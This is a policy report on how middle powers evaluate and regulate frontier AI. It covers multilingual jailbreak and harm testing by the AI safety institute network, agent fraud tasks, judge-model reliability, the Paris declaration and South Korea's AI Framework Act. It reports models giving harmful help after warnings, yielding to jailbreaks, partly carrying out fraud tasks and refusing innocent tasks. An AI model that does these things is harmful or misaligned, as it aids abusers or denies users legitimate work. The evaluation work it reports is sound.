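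For the language exercise, the institutes took English prompts from public test sets and produced more than 6,000 translations, which native speakers checked. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). Singapore ran all the prompts and sent the answers to the other institutes. Their annotators marked an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. Vij and colleagues name the two models but report their results only as "Model A" and "Model B".

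Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with little training data. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages. For Model B, it scored about 14 percentage points below the best of them. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm. That difference would have been more useful to a Kenyan ministry choosing between the models than the average gap between languages.

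The judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the figure was 5% or less. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge model passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The tested model explained what the sample would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge model passed this answer, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user.

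These percentages are rough because each language had only a single run, most had few annotators, and some had only part of the prompts. Both models are also now well behind the most capable models.

### Fraud and leaks by AI agents

The agents did much worse than the chatbots. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Seah and colleagues take this as a sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots, but they warn that the models and tasks differed between the two.

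The pass rates probably make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail innocent tasks by refusing to help or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed in execution. A low score therefore reflects both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, which need different responses. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting each type of task separately.

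English had the highest pass rate overall, at about 40%, but its slight lead came only from the larger model. There was no consistent pattern across languages. On Telugu tasks, only about half of the smaller model's output was in Telugu.

Agents were also harder to judge. The better judge disagreed with humans in at least 15% of cases in every language, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been one of the easier languages for the judge in the earlier exercise, so a judge that works for conversations may not work for agents. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as innocent. In others, an agent began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question. Human annotators counted this as partial compliance, but some judges passed it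 because the agent had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

Some of the disagreement is over cases that people also find uncertain. For example, annotators differed over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. But an institute cannot publish a judge's verdicts as they stand when they differ from people's in a third of cases.

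The French and South Korean institutes each ran useful variations. France's institute noticed that the judges had to work out the type of each task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote a simpler prompt. South Korea's institute tested one agent at eleven temperatures and found no significant difference. It also found that larger models usually passed more tasks than smaller ones, except for one large model that did worse on fraud. The Korean testers suspected that the judge had mislabelled some of that model's results.

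### What a country gains by testing in its own language

A country that tests in its own language can find failures that English tests miss. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was given 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 9.3% of its answers in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer, so cost need not stop a government from doing something similar. However, it relied on machine translation and an automated judge, and the joint exercises suggest that people who speak the languages need to check the exact percentages.

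The most valuable contribution a country can make is probably people who speak its language. They can check whether an institute's automated judge works in that language, which can't be determined from English scores. They also recognise refusals that an outsider might miss. Vij and colleagues report that models avoided blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct rejection would seem impolite.

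Local testers also know local law. Canada's institute evaluated the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt asked for help that counted in the test as infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, so a model that helped would have failed. The Canadian testers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, which means helping would not have broken Canadian law.

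A country can also add tests for risks that matter to it. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools to run them. Adding tests is most useful for risks that depend on language and culture, such as fraud.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

A country that contributes tasks may still be unable to test what it wants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in these exercises and in a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led in November 2024. It distinguishes deciding what to test from controlling the computers, money and model access that a test needs. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

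Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's role grew from annotating Kiswahili answers to writing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Canada translated and annotated Farsi and Cantonese and helped analyse the hacking results. Canada is rich, so a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain why neither country appears to have run a model. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Canada's new testing laboratory may change its role.

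Kenya is a member, but sources disagree on whether it has an institute. Schwab and colleagues found no Kenyan evaluation body, while Adan and colleagues describe a Kenyan AI safety institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, though apparently no dedicated computing power. The accounts may differ because Schwab and colleagues counted only bodies named in official documents. In any case, four Kenyans contributed to both papers, so Kenya has done more than attend meetings.

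Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise and be free to publish. Access to open-weight models mostly requires computers and staff, and modest resources can be enough. A South African team, for instance, built and ran its own benchmark on university hardware and some rented computing, without outside funding. Access to closed models would require the developer's consent (see "How an institute gets access to a model").

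Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The Network has since put more visible effort into agreeing on how to test.

### The Network after its change of name

The Network began in November 2024 with ten members (the nine participants above and the United States) and had the same members in July 2026. India, Germany and Switzerland have named institutes but are not members, which helps explain why the exercises tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute to check the results.

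In December 2025, the Network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its new name, which dropped "AI Safety Institutes" and is abbreviated NAAIMES. Britain became its coordinator. In a 9 December press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government called the change a "re-focus" on the science of measurement. The narrower purpose may have made it easier to keep the United States involved. NIST, the American standards agency, announced the members' next joint text in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

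That text, from February 2026, listed eight points of agreement. They include setting clear objectives, explaining methods so that others can repeat a test, checking transcripts for errors, estimating uncertainty and writing the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. The members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures. An official with no technical staff could use the list to decide whether a developer's test report deserves attention.

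The members completed their first best-practice document when they met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES (2026) wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses, and built on existing guidance, especially the American document NIST AI 800-2. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers automated evaluations and explains how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, and log and debug a test. These topics all concern measurement, so evaluators who follow the advice will get more reliable results but will still have to decide what score is too high.

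The document also leaves some questions about methods open, and individual members have published their own answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, not only the models inside them. This matters to countries that mostly use AI rather than build it, because a bank's chatbot also has instructions, filters and tools that can make the model safer or more dangerous. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether closer testing is worthwhile.

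In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. But withholding test questions prevents other institutes from checking the results. Institutes that trust each other could share the questions privately, but that requires secure channels, which the Network's public guidance cannot provide. The members' next task is to develop best practice for more difficult tests, particularly of agents.

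### Partnerships between two countries

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that they had first announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share sensitive reports partly through Five Eyes, an existing intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They also plan to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and to work together on security standards that each country could recognise.

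The promises about testing are weaker. The governments said they were "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but announced no dates or budget for either. Exchanges would help Canada because its institute is still setting up a laboratory, while British testers have years of experience with unreleased models. In return, Canada could offer research talent and its work on languages. But British testers may not be free to share everything a developer has shown their institute in confidence, so the partnership does not guarantee Canada the same information about a new model.

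Japan and South Korea held their institutes' first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. About thirty researchers and engineers took part, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Until then, the Japanese institute had worked mainly with Britain, the United States and American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with which it had memoranda.

The Japanese institute presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight working groups cover subjects such as bias, disinformation, jailbreaking, leaks and agents. The Korean institute presented its work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. The two institutes also discussed tests for different languages and cultures, in which both have a clear interest. In the joint exercise, Japanese and Korean were among the three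 languages where jailbreaking worked best, and the automated judge was least reliable in Japanese.

The workshop is better evidence of a growing working relationship than of a shared testing programme, because the institutes did not sign an agreement or announce a joint test. Still, two neighbours with similar problems may find it easier to design a test together than ten governments would.

Japan's institute does more testing than its original role as a coordinator would suggest. It measured how well models could develop code for cyber-attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 points out of 16, and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22.

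### The Paris declaration of November 2026

The most ambitious recent text on shared testing, the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, came from outside the summit series. It came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty leaders, company heads and researchers took part, many of them by video.

The list of signatories to the joint declaration on the Paris call grew from six governments to nine within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version that the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025.

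Nine companies are on both the Canadian and Dutch lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Japan's Sakana AI is only on the Canadian list, and neither government explains why. The Canadian list also includes four civil-society organisations, one of which is Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework would focus on cyber-attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI. They recognised that the Network could help make methods and results comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository,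 which could include test results and benchmarking tools.

For a country without its own testers, the promise to publish is the most useful part. Officials in Sierra Leone could compare results from several institutes without reconciling different formats. But the declaration sets no deadline, doesn't name anyone to run the repository, and lets each signatory decide what counts as sensitive. Institutes are most likely to withhold the results that matter most to governments, such as how much a model helps someone develop a biological weapon.

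Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support testing by qualified independent evaluators where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could keep this promise without giving access to any new institute. The companies also promised to provide ways to shut down models under their control. Other passages cover warnings about serious incidents and compliance with national safety standards, which depend on what each country's authorities can require.

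Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Stanciuc noted that the text has no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Josh Scott, writing for the Canadian technology site BetaKit, questioned how anyone would enforce the commitments and how well they could work without the two leading AI powers.

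The absence of some Network members may matter more for common testing. Only four of the ten, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, are on the Dutch list. The EU, whose AI Office has legal powers over developers, is missing, and so is Singapore, which led most of the joint tests. The declaration remains open, but if the missing members don't join, the signatories could end up with one standard format for results while the Network develops another.

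## Binding law, guidance and the models a law covers

No court can enforce the promises that signatories made in the Paris declaration. To oblige a developer to do something, a government needs binding law, which means a statute or regulation in force that creates enforceable duties. Guidelines, frameworks and strategies are only guidance, and a bill becomes binding law only after the legislature passes it and it takes effect.

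Middle powers have published a lot about advanced AI, but little of it is binding, and hardly any of the binding rules apply to the companies that train the models. South Korea is the main exception, but the criteria in its safety rules are so narrow that in January 2026 its government believed no existing model met them.

### How Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues broke each AI policy document into its separate provisions. Most inventories of AI policy only list documents, so they show that a country has a strategy or a law, but not what it requires or of whom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases, and ministry and regulator websites in twenty jurisdictions, which they had chosen for regional spread and for the languages the team could read. They used only official texts as sources, not summaries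 or news reports.

A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions dealt with risks specific to such models. Provisions on loss of control over an AI system, or on significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always qualified, because the researchers reasoned that narrow AI systems do not pose these risks. They left out defence and national security, court rulings and companies' voluntary commitments.

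They then extracted every provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Each record usually covers one section of a document and shows who bears the duty, what kind of document it is in and how firmly the drafters worded it. The researchers recorded an absence when a completed search found nothing in an area, so readers can distinguish a country with no rule from one that nobody checked. They recorded 205 absences. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

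The search found 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. More than half of these are from the EU, which has 26, and Brazil, which has 18. The United Kingdom has 12 and South Korea has 8.

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa have no binding document at all. France and Germany are bound by EU law but have added only guidance and strategy. The tenth seems to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.

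A country with many provisions does not necessarily regulate developers. All twelve British provisions are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Brazil's eighteen provisions come from criminal, judicial and electoral rules.

The binding documents are also vaguer about what they cover. Fifteen of the twenty never define general-purpose AI or any type of it, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do. A law that places duties on developers needs a definition, because a company has to know whether its model is covered, whereas a ban on fake sexual images works without one.

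Firm wording does not show that a provision is legally binding either. Schwab and colleagues coded 94 provisions as requirements, the kind that use "must", but most of them are in non-binding documents.

The researchers found six ways of arranging these rules within a country.

| Arrangement | Example | What the country has |
|---|---|---|
| One general AI law | South Korea | A statute covering AI across the economy, with a decree that fills in the details |
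| Inherited law | France | EU law, which applies directly, plus domestic guidance and strategy |
| Many scattered documents | United Kingdom | Sixteen documents and no general AI statute; the two binding ones cover particular sectors |
| Strategy first | Kenya | A national strategy and a code of practice, with a bill pending |
| Binding rules by sector | Taiwan | Two statutes for particular sectors and a general risk framework issued as guidance |
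| Proposal only | Chile | A single bill |

Some countries fit the scheme poorly. Like Kenya, Brazil is waiting for a general AI law, but it already has three binding documents in force. Schwab and colleagues do not place Japan in any of the six groups.

The researchers acknowledge that they recorded what the texts require and did not observe whether anyone complies. A long guideline with many sections adds more to the count than a short statute, so the totals show how much a country has written, not how strict its rules are. The four areas and their definitions come largely from the EU's AI Act, the OECD and the G7, which partly explains why the EU appears to have the most complete rules. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so the 22 percent figure describes these twenty jurisdictions and not middle powers in general.

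Of the 587 records, including the absences, the researchers extracted 116 by hand. Anthropic's Claude proposed the entries for the rest, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. None of the five researchers read Korean, German, Hebrew or Arabic well enough to work without machine translation, so the Korean results depend on translation and expert review. To test for one possible bias, the team removed twelve documents that had qualified only because they defined generative AI, and the overall pattern held.

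### Japan, where companies obey guidance

None of Japan's 25 provisions in the dataset is binding, so a count of binding provisions puts it level with South Africa, which has no relevant provisions at all. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert's example was a policy on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security reasons, which the government issued as guidance. The policy did not name its target, but everyone understood which supplier the government meant.

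Japan uses a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, rather than a statute, to set testing requirements for suppliers. The requirements are in procurement check sheets, and systems must be checked before release and again after a major update to the model. Ignoring the guideline is not illegal, but a company that does so may lose the contract.

Guidance also affects companies in other countries. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that disregards the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert in Chile says chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

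Guidance seems to work best when the body that issues it controls something the company wants, such as a contract or a licence. Japanese ministries have much less leverage over a developer in California that sells little to the Japanese state and holds no Japanese licence. The evidence for Japan is also thin, because it rests on an anonymous interview and the telecommunications example, which does not concern AI. Japanese guidance probably has more force than its legal form suggests, particularly for companies that deal with the government, but nobody has measured how much more.

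Japan has a national AI law, the 2025 Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as a "soft law" approach that favours innovation. The Act relies on government guidance, cooperation between interested groups and international norms rather than regulation and penalties. Although it is a statute, it therefore contains few binding duties that a regulator could enforce against a developer.

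This also explains why Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese document a year after the Act passed. They probably excluded the Act because it covers AI in general and has no provisions specific to general-purpose models. The Act's main effect may be to give ministries a firmer basis for issuing the guidance that companies already follow.

### The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries

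In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a second comparison. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to score each country on 22 indicators in six dimensions, including institutions and organisation, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability.

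Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on the other three. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had "relatively stable arrangements" for some indicators, including the ability to limit what a deployed AI system is permitted to do; a combined indicator for data governance, supply-chain security and oversight of open-source AI; and the reporting of incidents and near misses.

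This broadly agrees with Schwab and colleagues' finding that governments have been quicker to create bodies and plans than ways of checking what companies do. But the two studies measure different things. The Conference counts preparedness in many forms, including standards, training and international cooperation, so a country could do well without any binding law. Its results are better evidence of where governments have been active than of what they can require of companies.

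The authorship is largely Chinese. Everyone in the writing group works for the Conference, Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge is one of three co-leads. The contributors include the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, and European groups such as SaferAI.

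Developers contributed to this report on government oversight, which is a reason for caution, as it would be if OpenAI had contributed to an American one. However, the report does not rank countries and warns against reading it as a verdict on any of them, which reduces the scope for national bias. Its central finding also matches that of a team with no apparent connection to Chinese institutions. Both teams relied mainly on published documents, so they could have missed confidential arrangements between governments and developers.

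### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea is the only country in Schwab and colleagues' sample that has, on its own initiative, created binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its law is known in English as the AI Framework Act or the AI Basic Act.

The government first put such a law on its agenda in 2019. An early version lapsed in 2024 after objections from activists and the national human rights commission. Legislators then merged nineteen bills into one, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024. One committee chairman argued for passing the law first and fixing unfinished parts later. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a presidential decree that supplies many of the details.

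Much of the Act promotes the AI industry by supporting data infrastructure, training and start-ups. It also gives the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which the British institute lacks. The table shows the regulatory parts. Its information on which companies bear each duty comes from Park, who teaches law at Seoul National University.

| Part of the Act | What it applies to | Main duties | Who bears them |
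|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative AI and "high-impact" AI | Tell users in advance that a product uses AI; label generated content, and mark realistic fakes clearly | Companies that provide AI products or services |
| High-impact AI | AI used in fields such as energy, health care, hiring, lending and transport | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records; make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights | Developers and companies that provide AI products or services |
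| Safety | AI systems that meet three conditions, one of them about training compute | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor and respond to accidents; submit the results to the science minister | Developers |
| Local representative | Foreign companies above certain thresholds | Appoint a representative in South Korea | Foreign developers and providers |

The safety duties, in Article 32, are closest to the summits' agenda. Park says the article is in line with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but also traces part of it to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Unlike the ministers' statement in Seoul, the Act does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Schwab and colleagues found that it refers to broader kinds of risk, such as harm to public health, critical infrastructure and fundamental rights.

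Article 32 requires developers to assess risks but does not specify any test. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether another article does. In one passage they list Article 30 as a binding evaluation duty that applies to developers, but their main conclusion is that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

The details of how to comply are in documents that rank below the decree. The country's AI safety institute was responsible for drafting the safety guidelines, which the science ministry released on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*. The law firm Baker Botts describes a separate draft notice under which a developer would submit its results within three months of confirmation that the rules cover its system, within a month of any material change or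 new risk, and once a year after that. A draft notice for these developers was still out for consultation when Schwab and colleagues wrote their paper in the summer of 2026.

### Who has to protect whom

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to developers, distributors and deployers. The Korean Act has a single broad category, the "AI business operator", and left the ministry to define the roles through lower-level rules. The ministry wanted to avoid burdening every company that uses AI, so it interpreted the category to exclude most deployers.

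Park illustrates the result with software for screening job applicants. One company develops the software, a second resells it, and a third uses it to hire. Under EU law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties that protect the applicant. In South Korea, the developer and the reseller have duties towards the hiring company, which counts as the "user". Only the impact assessment protects the applicant, and companies merely have to make an effort to carry it out.

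This seems backwards, since a hiring company can protect itself through its contract and an applicant cannot. Park is not neutral, though. Since 2023 he has publicly argued against copying the EU's approach, and he chaired the group whose draft became a prototype for part of the government's AI action plan, which now calls for amending the Act. He also discloses that the science ministry helped fund his research. The confusion matters less for frontier AI, because the ministry's rules clearly place the safety duties on developers.

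Foreign developers have to appoint a local representative if they have total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million users in South Korea in the last quarter of the year. A previous fine under the Act can also trigger the requirement. The representative gives the ministry a contact inside the country, which many middle powers lack when they deal with an American or Chinese company.

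### Penalties and the grace period

The penalties are small. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,300), and there are no criminal penalties (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, Korea Herald). For a foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine would be 0.003 percent of that revenue.

The ministry cannot impose even this fine directly for breaching the safety duties. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI in advance, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglected its risk assessment would first receive an order and could avoid the fine by complying. The ministry can also issue suspension orders, which would probably worry a large company much more than the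 fine.

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it generally will not investigate or fine companies. The US government's International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the pause also covers corrective orders. Since a developer can be fined over the safety duties only after disobeying such an order, developers face almost no penalty for breaching those duties until the grace period ends. Officials have said they may extend it.

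*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that in November 2025 civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would "hinder AI competitiveness". The small fines and long grace period support the civil society groups' complaint more than the industry's, at least for frontier AI. A member of the National Assembly had proposed delaying enforcement by three years, but the bill failed to win support in committee.

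### Which models the Korean and EU rules cover

The Korean decree sets three conditions, and the safety duties apply only to an AI system that meets all of them:

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. Its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so carries extra duties, if its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut this by arguing that its model is an exception, but passing the threshold is normally enough for the duties to apply. In South Korea, the compute threshold is ten times higher and is only the first of three conditions.

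A worked example shows how much this matters. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The calculation gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than three times the EU threshold but about a third of the Korean one. The developer would have extra duties in France and Germany but no safety duties under Article 32 in South Korea, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

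To reach the Korean threshold with a model of 400 billion parameters, the company would need about 42 trillion tokens. If it kept to 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model would reach the much lower EU threshold with a little over 4 trillion tokens.

The approximation works best for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation should count only those. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds. A model announced with a large parameter count may therefore not be covered.

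It is unclear whether any model has met the Korean conditions. In January 2026, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad had. But Park cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which he calls speculative, that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about 3.8 × 10²⁶, both well above the threshold. The leading models of the time almost certainly met the second condition, so officials presumably doubted the compute estimates or thought the risks were not severe enough. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the January assessment may no longer hold.

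The threshold is set in the decree, so the government can change it without going back to the National Assembly. It has shown no sign of doing so. Amendments to the decree due to take effect in July 2026 aim to promote the industry through measures on public purchasing, start-up investment and research institutes, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### Arguments about compute as a measure

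Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better data and training methods let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models that would once have exceeded it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training or let it use more computing power on each answer. The World Internet Conference credits both methods with strengthening recent models. Computing power used on answers does not count as training compute.

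Supporters of thresholds can reply that the number is meant to select models for closer examination, which should then assess how dangerous they are. Compute is well suited to this first step because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model whose abilities can be tested. The number is also hard to dispute once both sides agree on how to count.

This reply works better for the EU than for South Korea. The EU's lower threshold may catch some harmless models, but this does limited damage if their developers can show that they are harmless. South Korea considers a model's risks only after it passes a higher threshold, so its law will miss any dangerous model trained with less compute. The other two Korean conditions do not help, because they can only exclude more models. The second of them could exempt a dangerous model once newer technology has overtaken it.

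Kim and Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, published by the American think tank ITIF, object that compute thresholds, like labelling rules and the high-impact category, are reporting duties that add more to companies' administrative burden than to their accountability. The objection has some merit, since a developer could file a careful risk report and change nothing about its model. But it concerns the duties a law imposes, not how the law selects models. A compute threshold also spares small companies the burden, because they cannot afford to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. No Korean model had reached that level when Park wrote.

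Middle powers also cannot easily check how much compute a foreign developer used to train a model. If the developer does not publish the figure, officials have to rely on its word or on outside estimates of the kind Park calls speculative. A legal duty to declare the figure would help, provided the country could punish a false declaration. Schwab and colleagues report that researchers are also working on ways to verify training compute through hardware or cryptography without exposing the model, but no law in their sample requires such verification.

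The alternatives also have difficulties. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and deliberately sets no compute threshold. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but a government would have to test a model before it knew whether its law applied, and most middle powers have no guaranteed access to unreleased models. A law can also define its scope by what a model produces, as Singapore's framework for generative AI does, but it would then cover a small image generator and exclude a highly capable model that generates no content.

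Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or a type of it, fifteen rely on a written description, the kind of content produced, or both. Only the EU and South Korea use a measurable property of the model. A numerical threshold has faults, but two governments can align one more easily than a description. If South Korea lowered its threshold to 10²⁵, or the EU raised its own to match South Korea's, a developer could do one calculation for both, although South Korea's other conditions would still differ.

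### The bills that stalled or lapsed

Several other countries have tried to pass general AI laws. Schwab and colleagues note that the most demanding drafts tend to come from countries with less developed AI industries, while countries with larger industries have preferred voluntary approaches. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria still had bills pending on 30 July 2026.

Among the richer countries without a binding AI law, Canada came closest to passing one. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have reformed privacy law. The bill lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, eleven days after South Korea passed its own law, which had borrowed the term "high-impact AI" from the Canadian one. A Canadian expert who did not expect broad regulation to follow told Schwab and colleagues that the government prioritises commercialising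 AI. Canada also has a voluntary code, but the expert said it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023 and has been delayed, but the Senate has approved it and it is now before the Chamber of Deputies. Meanwhile, the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, has issued binding rules on the courts' use of AI, and the electoral court has issued them for synthetic campaign material. These rules may have made the bill seem less urgent, but they do not replace it, because they impose no duties on the companies that develop the models.

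Chile's government introduced its AI bill in May 2024, and the lower house approved it and sent it to the Senate. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts. One said that a later version was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Both experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

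Park argues that such cases reflect a wider move by governments, since about 2025, away from general AI laws and towards lighter regulation. He cites American criticism of the EU at the Paris summit and the EU's decision to simplify its Act and delay parts of it. This shift probably made it harder to defend a bill based on the European model, though it does not explain why Chilean civil society also opposed one.

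Kenya's much newer bill dates from February 2026 and was still before a Senate committee at the end of July, so it is too early to say it has stalled. If it passed as drafted, it would put mandatory duties on developers. Kenya currently has no binding law on general-purpose AI.

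## Who can act on a test result

An AI safety institute can usually test a model and report what it found. Delaying the model's release or requiring changes to it takes a separate legal power, which few governments have given to anyone. Tracing one test result through seven governments makes the difference clearer.

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in two weeks. Testers recruit people with no hacking experience and ask them to break into a simulated company network, which takes ten steps. People with only a search engine rarely get past the second step, while those who also have the model, with its safeguards on, usually reach the eighth. Researchers call this a human uplift test because it measures what a model adds to what people could already do. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only two of the documents they mapped, the EU's Code of Practice and a 2024 description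 of the British institute's methods.

After the test, someone still has to decide whether this much help is too much, and the developer may argue that defenders benefit from the same abilities. The documents in the sample name sixteen kinds of test or check, but most leave out the threshold, the benchmark and what counts as failing. So in most of the seven capitals, officials could not point to any text under which this model had failed.

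### Brussels: what the developer must do

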